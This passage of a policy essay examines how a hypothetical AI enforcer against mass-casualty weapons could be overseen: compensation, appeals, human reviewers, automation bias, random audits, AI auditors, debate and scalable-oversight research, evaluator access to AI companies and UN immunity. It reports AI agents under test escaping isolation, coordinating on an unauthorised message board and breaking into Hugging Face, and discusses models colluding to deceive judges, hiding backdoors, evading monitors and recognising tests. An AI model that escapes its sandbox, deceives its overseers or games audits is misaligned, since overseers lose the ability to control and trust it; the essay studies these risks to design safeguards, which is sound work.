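Compensation varies widely. In *A v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights awarded the detainees between €1,700 and €3,900 each, although Britain had held some of them for more than three years. Suits against individual officials may also fail. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of Muslim men could seek damages from FBI agents personally. The men said the agents had put them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants. Lower courts later held that the agents were immune.

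The student would face a more basic obstacle if the law paid only for unlawful acts, because the enforcer might have followed its approved rule exactly and still been wrong about her. Germany handles a similar problem in criminal cases by compensating many people for pre-trial detention when the case against them fails, and they don't have to prove that an official was at fault. In 2020 it set the payment at €75 for each day in custody, plus financial losses. At that rate she would get €1,575 for three weeks, and the cost of the ruined experiments might be far higher.

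A no-fault scheme for an enforcer should pay much more than that. The enforcer would protect the public from mass death but harm a small number of innocent people, so it seems only fair that the public compensate them. High payments would also give the government a financial reason to reduce wrongful flags.

### The student's appeal

The best parts of these systems could be combined into a procedure that would probably free the student within days.

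1. At the airport, officers give her a signed receipt and the gist: the enforcer suspects her of preparing banned biological work because of two supplier orders, a machine booking and two flights. This already fails if the government persuades a court that a weapons ban justifies an exception to the duty to disclose.
2. She meets a special advocate who hasn't yet read the secret file. Because the gist mentions the orders, she explains that the first supplier ran out and tells the advocate where to find its email. If the gist had said only "suspicious purchases", she might never have thought of it.
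3. The advocate's technical expert adds the email to her file and reruns it, which brings her score below the threshold. This step goes well beyond what special advocates can do today.
4. A judge releases her and reopens the laboratory, but unless the ruling also covers the pattern, the enforcer may flag her again next term.
5. The operators correct her record and notify everyone who received it. Foreign governments could ignore the correction, as the United States did with Arar.
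6. A no-fault fund pays her, though perhaps not the six colleagues, whom nobody detained.

Her great advantage throughout is that somebody else's records support her explanation. A researcher who had ordered from two suppliers because she was impatient, or borrowed the machine to try an idea she never wrote down, would have no such records to show the judge. Even with a full gist and an excellent advocate, that researcher could only say, as a real plotter would, that she had meant no harm.

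## Can human oversight keep up with the enforcer's speed and scale?

A researcher with no records to back up her story needs a person to hear it and decide whether to believe her. Tens of thousands of other people might need the same thing in the same year. A government could hire enough reviewers to hear everyone, but it would be harder to keep the reviewers attentive or give them time to finish before the enforcer acts.

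### Enough reviewers

Suppose the 80,792 flags in the worked example arrive over a year and a reviewer spends 40 hours on each, reading the file, calling a supervisor and rerunning the software. That takes about 3.2 million hours a year, or about 1,800 full-time reviewers at 1,800 hours each, which is fewer than the number of police officers in many cities. Even if the enforcer raised one alert a year about every living person and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the work would take about 74,000 people, compared with the well over a million on active duty in the American armed forces.

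These averages don't show how long the queue could get after a sudden surge in cases. The 1,800 reviewers could finish about 220 cases a day. If a faulty update caused the enforcer to flag 5,000 people in one day, the last of them would wait about 23 days for a decision, even if no new flags arrived. That is slightly longer than the biology student spent in her cell. The government would need a trained reserve of reviewers, and would have to pay for it even in years when nothing went wrong.

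An agency might also not want to hire people to check its enforcer, because saving staff is a large part of the appeal of such systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using an AI targeting system called Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

### Enough attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer with this bias might spend all 40 hours looking for reasons to agree with the enforcer.

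*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that require people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction an agency can get around by adding an official who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

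People also make mistakes when they overrule a system. Green cites evidence that American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets its makers blame the junior official who approved the decision.

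Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic about trained people. He acknowledges one study in which child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush it. All four that found no bias tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. But the London police and the American judges were also doing their own jobs, so expertise alone isn't enough.

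Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on people with military training. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answer after receiving advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age, who had done the same task three years earlier. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

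Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The results suggest that training can help, but the researchers could not show that it caused the difference. They also tested quick judgements with clear answers, whereas someone reviewing the student's flag would have a week and might never learn whether the decision was right.

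Extra time might not make reviewers more careful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. The effort required to correct a mistake seems to matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer could confirm the student's flag with one click but had to write a report to reject it, the enforcer would get many confirmations that meant little.

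The rarity of real plotters would make the job even harder. At 40 hours a case, each reviewer would handle 45 flags a year. With about 101 innocent people flagged for every plotter, they would see a plotter about once every two years. A reviewer who rejected every flag would be right 99 per cent of the time, but I would be surprised if many did so. If they released a plotter who went on to commit a massacre, the file would show that they had made the decision, while few people would ever find out that they had confirmed a flag against an innocent person.

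According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this second check for police and border work, where a false match can do the most harm. Like the Act's logging duty, these rules probably wouldn't bind an enforcer.

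A legal duty to stay aware of a bias is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such requirements. An overseer could instead measure how often reviewers confirm false flags, by mixing files about people known to be innocent into their ordinary work. If reviewers confirmed the enforcer's flags on 30 of 200 planted files, they would be missing 15 per cent of its mistakes. If two reviewers judged each file independently, both would miss only about 2 per cent of the mistakes. But they would have to work without seeing the enforcer's score or each other's conclusions, or they would tend to miss the same ones.

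The tests would need to continue for as long as the enforcer operated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Planted files could also provide evidence for Green's alternative to today's policies, which would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, show that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. A government couldn't publish the enforcer's files, but it could publish the share of planted mistakes that its reviewers caught.

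### Disputed checks in Gaza

The most serious allegations of careless review come from the war in Gaza, and Israel rejects them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing (The Washington Times, 2024). Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, says the list reportedly reached 37,000 people and the check mostly confirmed that the target was a man.

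The Israeli military (IDF) replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes checks that took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people told the Post that the military originally required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration. Senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person.

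Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Nobody outside the military knows how long a typical check took. But if commanders did lower the standard, more conscientious analysts would not have solved the problem, because they would have been following the rules. An enforcer's operators could also lower the standard after an attack. The law could prevent this by fixing the minimum check in advance and letting only a court or legislature relax it.

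A staff shortage doesn't seem to explain the alleged haste. The Conversation relays an Israeli intelligence officer's claim that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But the Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets. The IDF said in early November 2023 that another AI system, the Gospel, had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day since the war began. If all 300 soldiers had spent an eight-hour shift each day solely on these targets, each target could have received about five hours of work. Many of the soldiers certainly had other duties, but the military probably had time for more than a glance. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests that any hurried checks probably resulted from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers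 of targets.

### What a random sample can catch

An overseer with a small staff could examine a random sample of flags. Suppose that one flag in every thousand involves an abuse, such as an official altering a file to harm a rival. The chance that *n* randomly chosen flags are all clean is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 2,995. A sample of that size therefore has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one abuse. At 40 hours a case, 67 reviewers could examine the whole sample in a year.

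The same sample does much worse against rarer abuses.

| Abuses among 80,792 flags | Chance that a sample of 2,995 includes one |
|---|---|
| 81 (one per thousand) | 95% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 1 | 4% |

Suppose the single abuse is the detention of an opposition leader a week before an election. The overseer would have to review 95 per cent of all flags to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it by random sampling. It would take far less work to review every case that involves a politician, judge, journalist or critic of the enforcer, along with every death and long detention, and to sample the rest.

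The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every abuse they see. If they recognised only half, they would need to review 5,990 cases for the same 95 per cent chance. Someone outside the enforcer must choose the sample, or the enforcer's operators could steer reviewers towards cases without abuses.

Good results from a sample can also be used to justify checking less. Ynetnews reports that Israeli intelligence checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, concluded that they were 90 per cent accurate, and approved the system for extensive use. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would have included about 3,700 by mistake. Identifying them would have required checking people individually, because the sample could only indicate roughly how many there were.

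### Forty-six days to an independent report

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been using an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three researchers who later investigated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* relays. OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the independent investigation give this timeline:

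| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | Independent investigators publish their report | 46 |

The victim announced the break-in four days before the operator traced it to its own agents. If the enforcer had detained the student on the day the attack began, she would have been released more than three weeks before the independent report came out. For cyber operations, Malik and colleagues propose giving operators 72 hours to notify a legislature, but the whole attack would have finished before that deadline.

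Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. If all three had only read the agents' messages for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They must therefore have depended heavily on selection or software. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

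The conditions for this investigation were fairly good. OpenAI let the researchers in, and they say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. An enforcer's operators might be much less willing to cooperate. METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Investigations like this can help prevent later failures, but they come too late to protect anyone from the failure being investigated.

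### Should the enforcer have to wait?

Supporters of fast military AI argue that delay leads to more deaths. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. The argument is even stronger for weapons of mass destruction. Suppose that each plotter who escaped would kill 1,000 people on average, and that waiting for a judge let 1 per cent of the 792 correctly flagged plotters escape. About 7,900 more people would then die each year, a far greater harm than the few days in custody that waiting would spare innocent people.

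Human review can also replace a correct decision with a fatal one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The best argument against unreviewed force is that an enforcer with military power could kill as many people as the weapons it bans. It might bomb a vaccine plant that it mistook for a weapons factory, or start a war by treating another state's exercise as an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the warning. He correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If an enforcer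 acted on its own findings, no person would check them before it used force.

It would also leave nobody clearly responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a "tracing" condition, which requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood and could influence it. A minister who approved the enforcer years earlier would hardly meet that condition for a particular killing. A person facing force, such as the researcher with no records, also has an interest in being heard by someone who can consider facts the rule left out.

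Speed matters most for stopping dangerous work, which often requires only locking a door or blocking an order. The worst mistakes involve force against people or buildings. A legislature could therefore let the enforcer lock doors and block orders at once, but make it wait for human approval before using force.

### Approvals, holds, limits and stops

Prior approval suits acts that nobody can undo, such as killing someone, destroying a laboratory or detaining a person for weeks. The workload would be manageable if milder checks came first. In the earlier example, those checks left about 1,600 people under suspicion, and 35 full-time judges could spend 40 hours on each person's case. In urgent cases, several judges and their staff could share the work and finish within a day.

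For milder acts, the enforcer could impose a short hold that a judge must confirm. It might lock the student's laboratory for 48 hours, after which the doors would open automatically unless a judge had confirmed the hold. If the operators were slow to produce evidence, they would lose the hold. The law would have to stop them from renewing it on the same evidence. Planted files could show whether judges were confirming every hold just before the deadline.

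Short detentions would still do a lot of harm. If the enforcer held 80,000 innocent people for 48 hours each, they would lose about 440 years of freedom in total, compared with 4,600 years if it held them for three weeks. The enforcer should therefore normally lock equipment, and detain people, even briefly, only if they could still do serious harm with the equipment locked.

A rate limit would cap how many interventions the enforcer can make in a day. If the cap matched the 220 cases that reviewers can finish in a day, the faulty update that flagged 5,000 people would harm at most 220 of them on the first day. But plotters could set off false alarms to use up the cap before they acted. A duty judge would need the power to raise the cap for a day, and the enforcer should rank its flags by danger so that decoys aren't handled first just because they were flagged first.

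An automatic stop would suspend new interventions when something looked wrong, such as judges rejecting an unusually high share of the day's holds. According to the European Commission's page, a stop under Article 14 must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A factory robot may only need to stand still, but an enforcer that did so could leave innocent people in locked cells and real plotters unwatched. It would be safer for the enforcer to keep watching while existing holds expired on schedule and people decided on any new interventions.

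These controls would work badly against a plotter who already has a finished weapon and could use it within minutes. No court could rule in time, and locking a laboratory would make no difference. Police in many countries are allowed to shoot someone who is about to kill, but an officer makes that decision and has to answer for it. A legislature could require an officer on duty to approve any lethal force by the enforcer and to answer for the decision. That officer might have five minutes to decide and no evidence except the enforcer's own flag.

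## Could other AI systems do the overseeing?

An officer with five minutes to decide on lethal force can't read the enforcer's log or rerun a file, but another AI system might. A legislature, court or inspectorate could run its own AI auditor, which would read every log entry, compare it with the records of banks, airlines and courts, and pass doubtful cases to people. In the biology student's case, it might detect on the third day that the court had authorised only two days in custody. It might also find the supplier's out-of-stock notice, rerun her file with the notice, and send both scores to a judge, who would decide whether to release her.

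Such an auditor would be much better than a random sample at finding rare abuses. If it read every file and recognised nine abuses in ten, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered file, compared with 4 per cent for the sample of 2,995 flags.

The auditor would also raise false alarms. Suppose a log has a billion entries, one in a million is improper, and the auditor wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the proper ones. It would then report 900 of the 1,000 improper entries and about 100,000 proper ones. Nine people working full time for about a year could spend ten minutes on each report, but fewer than one report in a hundred would be a real problem, so the reviewers could easily get used to dismissing them.

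### Critique and debate

The auditor would often be less capable than the enforcer, because a government would probably use its best model for the enforcer and a court would have a smaller budget. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Checking a specific claim is often easier than finding it, and these methods rely on that difference. For example, someone who could never write a particular program can still see that it gives the wrong answer once they are shown the right test.

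In critique, one AI system lists the faults in another's work and a judge checks each one. A critic might point out that the student's file leaves out her supplier's notice, an omission a clerk could confirm in a minute. But if the critic finds nothing, the judge can't tell whether the file has no faults or the critic missed them.

Debate gives the critic an opponent. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either of them. A debate about the student might go like this:

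1. One system argues that the flag was justified because she split an order between two suppliers, as someone hiding banned work might.
2. The other replies that the first supplier had run out.
3. The first objects that the notice in her email could be a forgery.
4. The second points to the supplier's own copy, with its date.
5. The judge checks that copy and decides.

The judge only has to settle the point on which the two sides still disagree, not follow the enforcer's whole reasoning. In one earlier experiment, people who couldn't read a story answered 88 per cent of questions about it correctly after following a debate between AI models that could read it, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

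Debate could fail if the two systems cooperated to deceive the judge. It could also favour positions that are easier to argue, whether or not they are true. For example, the claim that a researcher could kill a million people is more gripping than the explanation that a shop had run out. Debate would also do little for the researcher who ordered from two suppliers out of impatience, because no record would settle the dispute.

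### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to keep control and the other tried to evade it. They ranked the models' general ability by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. These scores work like chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven by the standard formula. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

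| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but 51.7 per cent is close to no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

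These estimates allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. The figures in the table use whatever number of steps gives the best chance of success.

The games themselves gave some grounds for hope. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than defenders, but mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest defenders, so the 10 per cent estimate may depend heavily on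 its assumption that the trends continue in straight lines. But the researchers only instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be harder to catch.

Engels and colleagues also show how small risks add up when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If the enforcer received an update every month and each audit had a 99 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that all 120 audits over ten years succeeded. Their calculation assumes that one failure means permanent loss of control. That is too pessimistic for ordinary errors, which the next month's audit might catch, but realistic for an update that taught the enforcer to mislead its auditor.

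More realistic tests, such as the *AuditBench* search for planted behaviours, have given mixed results. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has set out to find scaling laws for automated monitors of AI behaviour (METR, 2025).

For now, a public body would do best to give its auditor questions whose answers are easy to check. A system far weaker than the enforcer can tell whether a court order exists or whether a detention outlasted it. Working out whether the enforcer secretly favours one country's laboratories is much more like the games that overseers lost.

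### Shared blind spots

An auditor is also of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the enforcer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers also measured how similarly each judge and model answered multiple-choice versions of the questions. They adjusted for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions by chance.

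AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between resemblance and marks averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51 per cent to 41. Some of the correlation arose because better models also resembled the judges more. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

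Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. So a court that bought its auditor from a rival of the enforcer's developer might get less independence than it expected. The models are about two years old and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in an enforcer is unknown.

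Shared mistakes can remove much of the value of a second auditor. Suppose the enforcer makes 1,000 mistakes and each auditor misses 100 of them. If the auditors' misses are unrelated, the second auditor catches 90 of the 100 that got past the first. But suppose no available model notices 50 of the mistakes, perhaps because all the models learned from similar text that ordering from two suppliers is a sign of concealment. Each auditor misses those 50, plus an unrelated 50 from the other 950. The second auditor then catches only about 47 of the 100 that got past the first.

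| Number of auditors | Mistakes missed by all, if unrelated | Mistakes missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

With the shared blind spot, the second auditor catches only about half as many extra mistakes as it would without it, and any further auditors add almost nothing. The student's file would be among the 50, and ten auditors in a row would tell the judge that the flag on her was sound. Their agreement would make her position worse, since a judge might reasonably treat ten separate opinions as strong evidence.

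A second auditor that misses more mistakes could still be the better choice if its misses are unrelated to the first auditor's. If it missed 200 mistakes, only 20 would go undetected by both. It might be a simple program that checks fixed rules, or a small team of biologists who know how often suppliers run out of stock. Before choosing a second auditor, an overseer could plant known mistakes in a set of files and count how many the first auditor and each candidate both miss.

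### Who builds the auditor, and who pays?

The enforcer's developer shouldn't also build the auditor, because a hidden loyalty or a flaw in the developer's training methods could end up in both systems. The auditor also needs its own access to custody registers, supplier records and court orders, or the enforcer's operators could steer it away from the student's file.

People outside the executive should appoint the auditor's managers, who should decide when to update or replace it. Otherwise a government embarrassed by its findings could install a less strict version under the pretext of maintenance. The legislature could guarantee the auditor's budget for several years and require votes from opposition parties to approve any cut.

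AI companies have begun to test similar arrangements with human evaluators. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. These evaluators examine companies, which can at least answer their questions, but they also need access, money and freedom to publish.

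In negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced the stronger of the two programmes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.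 Newer evaluators get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to begin in early December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

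Critics noticed the difference from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The blogger Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

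Employees may have other reasons to keep quiet. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee who read the news would hesitate to contact an evaluator.

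Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses computing access that the companies provide. Anthropic pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the policy described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators may not hold equity in the company.

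Outside evaluators with good access have nonetheless contradicted a company in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

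On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. The study began before the September pledge and is separate from it. The researchers concluded that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

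An enforcer's operators would make the same argument about weapons, with more force. Transluce's agreement suggests a partial answer. Transluce will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if the public version has gaps. An enforcer's auditor could similarly send its full report to a court or legislative committee, as long as the operators had no say in who sat on it. The companies' arrangements are all voluntary, so a law creating an enforcer would need to turn them into rights, including a right for employees to speak to the auditor without asking permission.

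### Who audits the auditor?

The obvious objection to an AI auditor is that somebody has to check it too. If another AI system does that, it also needs a checker, and so on without end. Putting people at the top of the chain doesn't clearly solve the problem, because they may need AI tools to understand what they are reviewing.

Oversight can work without a perfect checker at the top. Shareholders learn about a company's accounts from its auditor, but also from tax inspectors, lenders and investors who have bet against it. Any of them may be incompetent or biased, but they have different reasons for looking. An enforcer could face similar scrutiny if several bodies ran their own AI auditors. The student's advocate would use one to search for mistakes that hurt her, a rival government would look for leniency towards other countries' laboratories, and an opposition party would look for both.

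Such checks can work well together even if each one is poor. If five auditors each caught half of the abuses and their misses were unrelated, about 3 per cent would escape all five. But if one abuse in ten fell into a blind spot they all shared, at least 10 per cent would escape, however many auditors there were. Adding auditors therefore answers the regress only to the extent that their blind spots differ. Five auditors built on the same model, or reading the same falsified log, would catch little more than one would.

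The auditor also needs less supervision than the enforcer because it has less power. It can miss a mistake or waste a reviewer's time, but it can't lock anyone up. People can test it with planted mistakes, although a capable auditor might recognise the test. It would become much more dangerous if judges began to release or detain people based only on its reports, so each report should cite records that a person can check.

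Rival governments that founded an enforcer together may not keep their different motives. They might become allies, or find it convenient to ignore each other's abuses. A law could reduce this risk by letting newcomers, such as universities and human rights groups, run AI auditors on any records they can lawfully see. The auditors would sometimes disagree. If the inspectorate's auditor found the student's flag sound and her advocate's found it mistaken, a judge would have to choose between them, but would at least know which record to ask for.

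## Who could overrule an enforcer that acts worldwide?

A judge who finds that the biology student was flagged by mistake can free her only if the enforcer has to obey that judge. A worldwide enforcer might seal a laboratory in one country because of data it held in another, under a treaty that exempted the enforcer from the courts of both. The student's country might not be allowed to withdraw from the treaty either. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse to monitor its citizens, even a well-governed one whose constitution protects privacy.

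No world legislature exists to oversee the enforcer as national legislatures oversee their own agencies. The UN General Assembly gives every state a vote, but on most subjects it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but it consists of only fifteen governments, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, so it couldn't hear the student's case. The enforcer might not even come from a treaty. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis could in theory be met by one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. People outside that country would then have no formal say.

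### Immunity and the Haiti cholera case

If an international organisation ran the enforcer, the student probably couldn't sue it. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. This immunity is justified because without it, any country's courts could block the UN's work or seize its money. A government that wanted a banned weapon would surely use its courts against an enforcer.

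The downside of immunity became clear in Haiti. In October 2010, cholera broke out downstream from a base housing UN peacekeepers from Nepal, and scientists later matched the strain to one from Nepal. Sewage from the base had very probably contaminated a river that many people drank from. The epidemic killed almost 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill.

The 1946 convention also requires the UN to offer some other way of settling private claims, and the UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, which the UN never set up. Lawyers submitted claims for about 5,000 victims in November 2011. Fifteen months later the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed in its duty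 to offer an alternative. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's role without accepting legal responsibility. The UN announced a $400 million response, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

So the UN decided for itself whether it had to answer the claims against it. An enforcer's lawyers could use the same argument, since almost any complaint about a flag would involve the policy behind it.

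Victims have sometimes sued a government instead. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had made leave a UN compound near Srebrenica in 1995. It set the liability at 10 per cent of the relatives' losses because it thought the men had little chance of surviving even if they had stayed. The student could try something similar if her own country's police detained her on the enforcer's orders, but she might have no government to sue if the enforcer's machines detained her.

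Replacing an official with an AI system can leave a victim without a remedy even within one country. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. American law lets the prisoner sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because the law doesn't count it as a person. The medical staff would have an excuse because the AI had deceived them, and the state would be immune.

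A treaty could solve much of this by waiving the enforcer's immunity in advance for compensation claims. A special tribunal would hear the claims and pay successful claimants from a fund that member states had already paid into. The enforcer would keep its immunity from national court orders to shut it down, so a hostile government couldn't use a damages claim to disable it.

### The nuclear and chemical inspectors

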